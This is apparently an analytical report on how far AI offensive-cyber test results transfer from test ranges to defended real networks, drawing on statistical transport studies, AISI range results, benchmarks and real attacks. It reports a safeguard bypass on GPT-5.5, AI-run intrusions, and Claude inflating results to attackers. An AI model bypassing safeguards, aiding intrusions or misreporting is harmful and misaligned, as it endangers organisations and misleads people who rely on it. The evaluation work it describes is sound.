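A person's recent earnings probably reflect many things that are hard to record separately, such as health and local demand for their skills. A complete record of a network's past break-ins might also reflect things that are hard to record separately. But predicting what people earn is easier than predicting how much training raises their earnings, just as Allcott could predict electricity use but not the response to a letter. Four locations were also too few to show which features of a place matter.

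### Can the measured part bound the unmeasured part?

Statisticians can also study these gaps using the many psychology experiments that have been repeated at different laboratories. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, divided the difference between an original result and its replication into chance, measured differences between participants, and everything else. They found little evidence that the measured differences contributed much. In some cases the data were too noisy to tell, but in others there was strong evidence that a reliable prediction would need features beyond those measured.

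*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) asked whether the measured part could at least indicate how large the unmeasured part might be. It used 680 studies at 65 sites from two projects, Pipeline and Many Labs 1, in which many laboratories ran the same psychology experiments. Reweighting was again not enough, because the response part was too large to ignore. The paper judged its methods by how often a prediction interval contained the actual result, so it gives no percentage of error removed to compare with the job training figure.

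They also found that the response part was often no larger than the mix part, but only after both were standardised, which roughly means dividing each by the natural spread of the variables behind it. If people at a new site differ from those at the old one by a fifth of a standard deviation on the measured features, an analyst would assume that the unmeasured influences have shifted by at most about a fifth of their own standard deviation. If scores among people with the same measured features have a standard deviation of 10 points, the response part should then be no more than about 2 points in either direction. The analyst still doesn't know the direction, but can widen the prediction interval by that amount.

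Measured and unmeasured features tend to shift about equally far when populations differ through many small, haphazard changes, none of them aimed at a particular variable. *Beyond Reweighting* derives this pattern from a random model of such changes and limits the result to natural shifts, as opposed to adversarial ones.

Defenders harden a system in order to change the outcome, so hardening is not a natural shift in this sense. Suppose a hospital hires a night team to handle alarms and leaves its software alone. An inventory of its machines would show no shift, so the bound would imply almost no change in response, even if the new team stopped nearly every attack. The method might still be useful for comparing small firms in two regions, where the differences have mostly accumulated by accident. It would be least reliable for comparing easy targets with hardened ones, which is the comparison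 AI evaluators most want to make.

### Experiments whose results carried over

Some results hold in new settings without adjustment. *Many Labs 2* repeated 28 published psychology findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, testing each finding in about half of its 125 samples. Fifteen of the findings produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Effect sizes depended more on which finding was being tested than on the sample or setting (Klein et al., 2018). It made little difference whether people took part in a laboratory or online, or whether they came from a Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic society.

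Nearly half of the findings failed to replicate by the usual standard, and an effect close to zero everywhere will hardly vary between sites. The consistency across samples is therefore weak evidence for predicting how much a large effect would vary.

*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024) similarly found, from 86 studies of research methods, that results varied less between populations than between study designs or ways of analysing the data. For tests on broadly similar networks, the tester's choice of tools and scoring might likewise matter more than the choice of network.

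The most detailed evidence on measured features comes from survey experiments, in which people read different versions of a text and then answer questions. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared 27 experiments on national samples of Americans with repeats on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample, but the average effects were already known to be similar. The researchers wanted to know whether this was because everyone responded in much the same way, or because people responded differently but the differences were unrelated to who joins Mechanical Turk.

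They estimated each effect separately for up to 16 groups defined by age, education, sex, race, party and ideology. In 393 comparisons between a group in the national sample and the same group on Mechanical Turk, the effects differed significantly 59 times, or 15%. If there were no real differences, chance would produce about 5%, so some were probably real. But no group had significant effects in opposite directions in the two samples.

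Within a single experiment, the groups with the largest effects in the national sample usually did not have the largest effects on Mechanical Turk. Most groups had effects close to the overall average, so their order was largely noise. Coppock and colleagues concluded that the results carried over mainly because people responded similarly. As at Opower, reweighting by age or party would have made little difference, but here the reason was that there was hardly any gap to explain.

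They limit this conclusion to pairs of experiments that used the same treatments, outcomes and setting, and changed only the people. When someone cited the study as evidence that varying effects are rare, Gelman objected in *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019) that all effects vary and the question is how much. The two positions are compatible, because an effect can vary little among Americans answering questions on a screen and a great deal among schools or security teams.

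### Fertility across countries

*From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2019) examines a treatment that varies over much greater distances, using a natural experiment that occurs in every country. Many parents want at least one child of each sex, so those whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Because chance mostly decides a child's sex, census data can reveal the effect. The paper uses 142 census samples from 61 countries, covering almost 12 million mothers. On average, having two children of the same sex raised the probability of a third by about 4 percentage points. The paper also examines whether having two children of the same sex changed the mother's likelihood of working.

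They set aside each census in turn and predicted its effect from the others. They did this with no adjustment, then adjusting for features of the women (such as age and education), features of the country (such as income per person and the share of women who work), or both. In predicting the effect on having a third child, adjusting for the women's features reduced the error somewhat, and adjusting for the country's features reduced it much more. In predicting the effect on the mother's work, the women's features did not help, but the country's features again reduced the error considerably.

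The error also depended on how different the countries were. When the researchers used one census to predict another and adjusted only for the women's features, the error was close to zero on average if the countries were alike. For most of the features they examined, a difference of one standard deviation between the countries added 5 to 10 percentage points to the error when the outcome was having a third child, which is more than the average effect itself. Physical distance had no clear relationship to the error for this outcome.

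In a 2015 version of the paper, Dehejia and colleagues reported that the error shrank towards zero as samples accumulated if they predicted from the best-matched earlier census, but not if they averaged every available sample. They chose the best match using a model of which differences had caused errors before. From 1985 onwards, when they had 54 samples to choose from, the average error of these matched predictions for a third child stayed between about −3 and +2 percentage points. These errors are small next to those from mismatched countries, but still up to three quarters of the average effect.

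### Development programmes

Development programmes differ in where and how people run them. Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, gathered 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, from school meals to small loans. She used a hierarchical model to estimate how well existing studies of a programme would predict the results of a similar one. For the median combination of programme and outcome, the chance of correctly predicting the direction of the effect was 67%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical error was 2.15 times the size of the average effect. Sampling error accounted for only 9% of the observed variation, so larger studies would not have solved the problem.

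The chance of correctly predicting the direction of an effect varied widely between programmes. It was at least 90% for the effect of bed nets on malaria, of text-message reminders on attendance, and of conditional cash transfers (payments to families that meet conditions such as sending their children to school) on enrolment. For most outcomes of small loans and financial education, it was only slightly above 50%. A large average effect did little to make predictions more reliable, because programmes with large effects also tended to have effects that varied a lot.

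Vivalt then looked for the one characteristic that best explained the differences among studies of each programme. Across 36 studies of cash transfers and enrolment, accounting for it reduced the variance between studies by about a fifth. For deworming and children's weight, the reduction was about two thirds, but there were only nine studies and the characteristic was chosen because it fitted them best, so the result may not hold in others. In 2019 she described the overall improvement as modest, while in the article published in 2020 she wrote that study characteristics could reduce the variation "appreciably". Much of the variation remained. Government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, as in Kenya.

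### Why the findings differ

The kind of treatment explains part of the disagreement. A survey experiment delivers the same text to everyone and ends within minutes, so nothing at the site can interfere. A bed net also works much the same way wherever people sleep under it. Job training depends on local staff and employers, so the same programme can succeed in one town and fail in another.

AI attacks include both kinds. An exploit for a particular browser version should work on most machines that run that version with the same settings, so a result about it is likely to carry over. A complete intrusion into a company is more like job training, because it depends on how the company runs its network and how people respond when something looks wrong. A tester could therefore have good reason to generalise a model's success at building exploits and much less reason to generalise its success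 at taking over networks, even if both results came from the same evaluation.

The sites also differed more in some of these studies than in others. Coppock and colleagues compared two groups of Americans, while the fertility study compared countries with very different incomes and family sizes. The survey experiments are therefore a poor precedent for applying results from undefended networks to hardened ones.

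Finally, the studies measured different kinds of features. The job-training and Opower adjustments used features of individual people or households and explained little of the gap. Adding features of the country greatly improved the fertility predictions, and features of the utility likewise accounted for part of the decline in Opower's effects. These results don't prove that site features are always the better choice, because the share of women who work is unusually closely related to one of the outcomes in the fertility study. Still, testers should record features of the organisation as well as of its machines.

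### Prediction error at held-out networks

Matching two networks on a few configuration features is therefore weak evidence by itself that a result from one will apply to the other. In the job-training trials, 23 features left most of the variation between sites unexplained, and checking that two networks have the same patches and the same monitoring product covers far fewer. An evaluator needs to show that matching on those features has produced accurate predictions before.

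The direct way to do this is to hold out a site, as the fertility study did. The tester predicts the result for network $s$ without using any attacks on it, then attacks it and reports

$$
\text{error}_s = \hat{\tau}_{-s} - \hat{\tau}_s,
$$

where $\hat{\tau}_{-s}$ is the prediction from the other networks and $\hat{\tau}_s$ is the measured result. Repeating this for every network gives a typical error. The tester has to leave out the whole network, not just some of the attempts on it.

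The tester should also report the error without adjustment, because adjusting can make predictions worse. Allcott's linear method did so when he used it to predict each early Opower site's results from those of the other sites.

An average error over all the networks can hide large errors on the hardened ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester has six soft networks and two hardened ones, and that the predictions are off by 5 percentage points for each soft network and by 40 for each hardened one. The average error is about 14 points, but someone applying the results to a hardened network should expect an error nearer 40. The tester should report the errors for hardened networks separately, and should also try predicting results on the hardened networks from the soft ones alone.

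Part of any prediction error is due to chance, so testers need enough attempts per network to distinguish a bad prediction from random variation in the results. They also need enough hardened networks, because the errors on two give only a rough idea of the error on a third.

In the fertility study, the single census that best predicted all the others was the United States in 1980, which was in the middle of the range on the features that affected the result. An undefended network is at one end of the range of defenses, so a moderately defended network would probably be a better basis for predicting the rest. But a tester who already has many results from soft networks would learn more from a very different network, where predictions from those results are least reliable.

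## What happened when AI models moved from weak to hardened test networks?

In 2026, AISI ran AI models on two undefended test networks and then on a hardened one. This resembles the Opower comparison between early and later sites, except that AISI used newer models on the hardened network, so both the attacker and the target changed.

### Two undefended ranges

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, divides an attack on a small company into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Steps are more informative than takeovers here, because counting only takeovers would give Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that never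 got past the first machine.

Mythos Preview got stuck among the office computers in the second range, Cooling Tower, which is the one with industrial control equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also got stuck there, according to the news site The Decoder. GPT-5.5's first result on The Last Ones was two completions in ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* followed in May with results for a later version of Mythos Preview.

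| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May result | 3 of 10 | |

The rise from three completions to six could easily be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap that large would still occur about 37% of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had done it before. AISI pointed out that capability can jump without a new release. If in April someone had ruled out a Mythos Preview attack on a network like Cooling Tower, they would have had to withdraw that conclusion in May, even though the model's name was the same.

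Neither range had defenders, and AISI wrote in May that its evidence did not show how these abilities would translate to defended systems. AISI said only that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack hardened networks reliably, but Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that AISI had found it could not. That claim may be true, but AISI had not tested it.

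### Zero Energy

AISI then made its ranges harder, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways AISI strengthened this network, drawing on AISI's technical report. The corporate, management and research parts of the company each have their own system of user accounts. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated workstation, and machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them. Endpoint protection runs automatically. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

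AISI also left out the planted weakness that had guaranteed a way through each earlier range. This makes success more impressive but failure harder to interpret, because the network might have no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt on Zero Energy. That result alone could not show whether the model was too weak or the network had no usable flaw. Two later models got through, which showed that the network did have a usable flaw.

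The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and gave them no further guidance. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
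| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. That comparison doesn't show how the model performs against human attackers, since building a network and breaking into it are different jobs.

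The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on the undefended ranges. This model, at least, did not need a larger token budget for the harder network.

AISI reported that both Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the services they encountered, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is some reason to expect success elsewhere, because a model that can investigate an unfamiliar system has a chance even against targets with no known flaw. We can't tell from this behaviour how large that chance is.

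### The differences that remained

Suppose a manager wants to know how often a criminal using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into companies with strong defences, starting from outside their networks. The selection diagram for an attack already has the target's configuration $z$, detection $w$ and compromise $y$. This case also needs $r$, whether the model carries out the criminal's request instead of refusing it, and $f$, whether the attacker gains a foothold inside the network. Both come between the attack and the outcome.

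| How Zero Energy differed from the manager's case | Selection node points at | Probable effect on attacks outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| No security team responded to alarms | $y$ | Success less likely |
| The models started with more internal access than AISI intended | $f$ | Success less likely |
| AISI switched off one built-in Windows protection | $z$ | Success less likely |
| The machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | $z$ | Success less likely |
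| The network had no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems | $z$ | Unclear |
| AISI tested the models without OpenAI's cyber safeguards | $r$ | Success less likely |

The lack of a security team is the most serious difference in theory, because a difference that directly affects the outcome prevents the result from transferring at all. Zero Energy had more defence than The Last Ones because its endpoint protection could act automatically, but no person or AI system investigated what it found.

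The starting position was a mistake. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the company's outward-facing machines. If this were the only difference, and an attacker without a foothold always failed, the success rate in the population of interest would be

$$P^{*}(y \mid do(x)) = P^{*}(f \mid do(x)) \times P(y \mid do(x), f),$$

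provided that nothing hidden affects both how easy a network is to enter and how easy it is to take over. AISI's tests provide information only about the second factor. For its next version of the range, Thesis9 reports, AISI plans to test a start from outside and a start from an existing foothold separately. If a model then succeeded in, say, three of twelve runs from outside and all twelve from inside, the defenders of a similar network would know that their outer defences were doing most of the work.

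Reweighting can't correct for the differences in configuration here, because AISI tested only one configuration. AISI did no runs with newer updates or with the Windows protection, which it had switched off because the protection worked poorly with the range's virtual machines. How much the updates matter depends on whether they would have closed every route the models could find or only the ones they used.

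Cloud services and real users may not fit into $z$ at all, because an attack that involves a cloud provider or an employee has stages that don't exist in Zero Energy. AISI says a network without cloud services is unusual today. Zero Energy was also smaller than most corporate networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

The safeguards restrict only attackers who have to use the public version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk cyber help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Someone who obtained an unrestricted copy would face conditions closer to the test. Safeguards can also fail. AISI developed a general way around those on GPT-5.5 in only six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated them, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

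Most of these differences made the range easier, so by monotonicity a model's success rate on it is a ceiling for its success rate on a harder network. If the model succeeds in every run, that ceiling is 100%, and its success rate on the harder network could be anything. The argument that failure on easy targets rules out success on hard ones therefore doesn't apply to a model this capable, and any reassurance has to come from tests with the missing defences in place.

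The lack of internet access may have held the models back, and AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", much as OpenAI describes its own tests. They are a lower bound on what the models could do against Zero Energy and similar networks, but they provide neither a lower bound nor a useful upper bound for attacks on a company with a security team on duty.

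AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate these models Critical, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The target had no security team, but OpenAI's definition doesn't require one, so this doesn't count against the rating. The router error is a better objection, because a model that starts with access to protected services skips part of what "end-to-end" would normally include. The result still seems to meet the rest of the definition.

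### Did earlier scores predict the result?

A direct answer would compare each model's score on The Last Ones with its score on Zero Energy. AISI did not run Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 on Zero Energy, so the December results don't show whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, a question AISI raised in April. But two of the models that did attempt Zero Energy also took the same set of other tests, which Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes. These include FrontierCyber, which sets challenges on real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench, which covers complete attacks.

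| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |

These scores predicted which model would do better on Zero Energy, but not by how much. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded a little under half as often as GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs, which implies a true success rate of at least about 72%. If the ratio had held, GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded at least 33% of the time. It failed all ten of its runs, which a model with a 33% success rate would do only about 2% of the time. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so weak elicitation may explain part of the gap.

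In a long attack, a moderate difference in skill can produce a very large difference in results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting through a network takes ten difficult steps and a model has one chance at each. A model that succeeds at each step 97% of the time completes the whole attack in 74% of runs, while one that succeeds 60% of the time completes it in fewer than 1%. An evaluator who saw only the second model's failed runs could badly underestimate how close it was to succeeding, and might be surprised by how well a slightly better successor does.

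The difficulty labels also didn't predict performance well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Neither model solved an elite challenge, but GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardest range every time. Anyone who had inferred from its elite score that it couldn't beat this hardened network would have been wrong.

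AISI's narrower tests had a different limitation, because perfect scores can't show whether two models differ greatly on harder targets. By May, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks in one set on every attempt, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

AISI, too, underestimated the danger to its hardened range. It had seen the results from the undefended ranges and knew exactly how it had strengthened Zero Energy, yet it expected the new range to hold out "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had to predict both how much the new defences would help and how much better the next models would be. Because both changed, the outcome doesn't show which prediction was wrong. Running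 the April version of Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, and the Astra models on The Last Ones, would separate the effect of the defences from that of the better models.

### Twelve runs on one network

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100%. The 74% lower bound does not apply to hardened networks in general, because all twelve runs were on one network and contain no information about how networks differ.

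Let $\theta_s$ be the model's success rate on network $s$. Suppose a tester picks $J$ networks at random from the population of interest and makes $R$ runs on each. The variance of the estimated average success rate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta_s)}{J} + \frac{E[\theta_s(1-\theta_s)]}{JR}.$$

The first term comes from differences between networks and the second from chance within each network. More runs on the same networks shrink only the second term. If the model always beats half of all networks and never beats the other half, the second term is zero. Twelve runs on one network will then give either twelve successes or none, and further runs on that network would add no information.

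Spreading the same twelve runs over more networks would give a very different result. The table shows the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the average success rate across networks, assuming every run succeeded.

| Networks | Runs on each | Lower limit across networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 29% |
| 6 | 2 | 54% |
| 12 | 1 | 74% |

Even the 2.5% figure assumes that the network was drawn at random from the population of interest. AISI designed Zero Energy instead of drawing it from real companies, so strictly speaking its runs don't support any such limit.

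The router error gave the models the same head start in every run, so it helped the two Astra models in all 23 of their successes. More runs could not have averaged it out. A second team building a second network would probably have made different mistakes.

Testers have a reason to do more runs rather than build more networks. Twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs come to roughly $2,000 at the median cost, while the network took five months to build. Adding ranges from the same builders also helps less than the number of ranges suggests, because their networks may reflect the same habits and blind spots, which real companies' networks don't share. In SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits the company with designing and building its earlier ranges, and SpecterOps also worked on Zero Energy.

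### From Zero Energy to British companies

The NCSC discussed what the result meant for real networks in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as AISI's result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports the post's main claims. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that today's best models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those of companies that don't meet Cyber Essentials, its scheme of basic protections, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, another of its security standards. It adds that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

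This extrapolation is much safer than one from soft targets to hardened ones because it mostly goes from stronger defenses to weaker ones. If a model can beat a network with strong controls, monotonicity implies that it can beat a similar network with weaker ones. Companies that lack basic protections are also less likely to have a security team on duty at night, so the most serious difference between Zero Energy and a real network matters less for them.

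The claim still holds only if the attacker has a foothold and a model that will cooperate. For an attacker with an unrestricted model, the chance of compromising a company is the product of three probabilities: that the attacker gets in, that the model could then take over an unwatched network, and that nobody stops it. If the company resembles Zero Energy but has weaker controls, the second probability might be between 74% and 100%. If the chance of getting in is between 5% and 50%, and the chance that nobody intervenes is between 20% and 90%, the overall chance is between 0.7% and 45%. Those ranges are invented, but they show why the NCSC could reasonably say that some networks are at risk but could not have given a number.

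The NCSC also expects that such attacks would probably be detectable. This is a separate judgement that the success counts can't support, since AISI says the test did not show whether a model could avoid detection. Companies that rely on this judgement need someone to act on the alarms.

Recent attacks fit the NCSC's claim but are a weak test of it. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September and that none of them exploited new weaknesses. This is consistent with AI mainly endangering companies that neglect the basics. But the NCSC attributes the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, so the attackers were mostly not using anything like the unrestricted Astra models AISI tested.

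Cost is unlikely to protect many companies. KBY Technologies argues that a median of $168 per success won't deter a motivated attacker. That figure comes from a network where every run succeeded, but the argument holds even at a much lower success rate. If only one attempt in twenty succeeded and failures cost about as much as successes, each compromise would cost around $3,400.

The NCSC's forecast for open-weight models is less certain. AISI's reporting suggests that these models trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC concludes that they will probably reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. Attackers could then run them without a developer's safeguards, which would remove one of the differences between Zero Energy and a real attack. But a lag measured on other tests may not hold for hardened networks, where GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed much more than their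 other scores implied. In November, the open-weight model Beam had not completed any of Irregular's whole-attack scenarios.

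## What do tests and attacks on live systems add?

AISI built Zero Energy for testing, so it had no everyday users and no forgotten equipment. To learn how AI models fare against systems that people use, researchers can attack one with its owner's permission, or investigators can study past attacks by criminals and spies.

Authorised tests and real attacks have nearly opposite weaknesses as evidence. In an authorised test, the researchers know the target and can count every attempt, but the owner limits what the attacker may do and often how the defenders may react. Real attacks have no such limits, but the attacker picks the target, and outsiders rarely learn about failed attempts.

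### Real software with its protections left on

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that tests models on real systems in a laboratory. A model has to reach a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, on a target such as a physical phone, a database or widely used software. Irregular uses a hidden flag to verify success. It plants no flaws in the up-to-date systems and doesn't tell the model where to look. Where possible, it keeps the system's normal protections in place.

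Since nobody knows in advance how to solve a challenge, Irregular has to predict its difficulty and then check the prediction against the results. It also looks for partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a distinctive name on some phones. If a model that should have access only to the browser mentions that name, the model has probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never finds the flag.

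Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. For hardened software, these results are much better evidence than a score on planted flaws, because a flaw in a common component can affect every system that uses the component in the same way. But Irregular notes that a change as small as adding a browser extension or switching on one service can create or remove an attack route. The benchmark also doesn't yet penalise a model for setting off alarms, which Irregular mentions only as a possible extension. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can beat technical protections, but not that it can beat a security team.

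Real software also changes, which makes scores hard to compare over time. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the same model solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%, compared with 15% in the later set. Astra's 38% is nearly four times the earlier figure, but only 2.5 times its predecessor's score on the same challenges. Irregular's rule is to compare models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time, because flaws become public and vendors fix them.

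### Flaws that nobody has published

An attacker needs unknown flaws to exploit fully patched software. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI models in five software environments whose flaws had no public description or fix. The researchers had privately reported some of these flaws, which remained unpatched. Average attack scores, which included partial credit, ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 out of 1 across the environments. By contrast, three AI systems succeeded on 161 to 201 of 209 publicly known flaws (77% to 96%).

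The gap is not a reliable measure of how much patching helps. The two sets used different models and scoring rules, and the researchers had picked the five environments because they knew that kind of software well. Heldt and colleagues warn that these differences prevent anyone from attributing the gap to disclosure alone. Half the weight in the lower scores also came from runs in which the model got hints about where in the code to look, which a real attacker might not have.

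The leading developer also changed. On the public flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 201 times and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 167 times. On the unpublished ones, Anthropic's Opus 5 averaged 0.60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13. The newer versions and different supporting software may explain some of this reversal, but an evaluator still shouldn't assume that the best model on public flaws will also be the best on unpublished ones.

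Heldt and colleagues also found that after AI-written repairs had stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 checks. Some of those repairs were unfinished, so the share is a poor estimate for patches that software makers release. Still, it shows why grouping targets as "patched" in the transport formula is risky, since two patched systems may not be equally hard to attack.

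### Working networks

An organisation's network can have weaknesses even if every program on it is sound. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. AISI used a staging copy that held no real data but had the same defences and alarms as the original. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One of them found a five-step way to do this for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

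This exercise included a cloud platform and an organisation's real alarms, both of which Zero Energy lacked. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the models' autonomous activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it. Evaluators would need this kind of information to correct a result for differences in detection, but AISI gives no detection rate and doesn't report whether anyone would have acted on the alerts in time. The starting point also limits how widely the result applies, because AISI's researchers can run their own commands on its machines and most bank employees can't.

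A live network isn't necessarily a hard target. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten security professionals and several AI agents could find weaknesses in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The university required strict patching and monthly scans for flaws, yet every professional found at least one critical flaw that gave high-level control of a machine.

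The researchers scored each finding for severity and technical difficulty. Their own agent framework, ARTEMIS, came second overall when it used a mixture of models, with nine valid findings in ten hours. But the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the result shows what ARTEMIS could find while the defenders held back. A record of which actions the staff let through, and which findings depended on them, would help an evaluator estimate how ARTEMIS would have done against defenders who intervened.

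Lin and colleagues also ran one model, GPT-5, in two frameworks, both on the live network and on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges.

| Framework, running GPT-5 | Cybench | Points on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 |

The choice of framework hardly mattered on the benchmark, but on the network ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as many points as CyAgent. ARTEMIS beat half the professionals, while CyAgent scored lower than all of them. Each framework had only one scored run on the network, so luck may account for part of the gap. But CyAgent finished in under two hours, whereas ARTEMIS kept going for the full ten, and being able to keep track of a long search doesn't help on short challenges. An evaluator who had used CyAgent to rule out a danger from GPT-5 would have had weak elicitation, and couldn't have known it from the Cybench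 scores.

### Counting flaws or counting break-ins

Some exercises on real systems count the flaws a model finds. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports on nine UK government organisations that spent a month using frontier models to search their public code for flaws. They found 407 for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. One would have let an outsider run code on an automated build machine connected with a key digital service.

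This is useful to defenders, but it doesn't show how many of the nine organisations a model could have broken into. The models read code and did not attack running systems, and other safeguards already protected against some of the flaws. The Centre also doesn't give the number of repositories searched, so readers can't convert the 407 findings into a rate, even for code.

AISI had a similar experience when it asked models to review its platform's source code. This method produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the models claimed or impossible to exploit in practice. On the university network, only 55% of the findings from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were valid, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. An evaluator should therefore check whether each success was backed by good proof, such as a flag that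 appears only after a break-in, or only by the model's own report.

### Attacks that came to light

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an intruder used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. According to Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the intruder had limited skill and got in through login pages that were exposed to the internet and had weak passwords with no second login check, without exploiting any flaw in the devices. When targets were better defended, the intruder moved on to easier ones.

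AWS could describe the failures because the intruder had left working notes on a server that anyone could read, a record investigators rarely get. The intruder wrote of patched services, closed network ports and flaws that didn't apply to the victim's software. In one confirmed victim's network, the intruder judged the most important systems to be "well-protected".

AI developers can observe attacks through the requests that attackers send to their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Human operators chose the targets, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions. It also found that Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers, for example by claiming to have obtained login details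 that did not work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations. In another, a criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. These reports include counts that might be used to calculate a success rate, but each count has a problem.

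| Campaign | Targets | Successes | Problem with dividing one by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate intruder | Unknown | More than 600 devices | Nobody knows how many devices the intruder tried |
| State-sponsored group | Roughly 30 | A handful | The account bans interrupted the campaign |
| Chinese-speaking group | Roughly 50 | Three described | The group put its hands-on effort into Chinese organisations |
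| Criminal attacking AI companies | Roughly 30 | None reached the stated goal | Stealing a company's access keys would be an easier goal |

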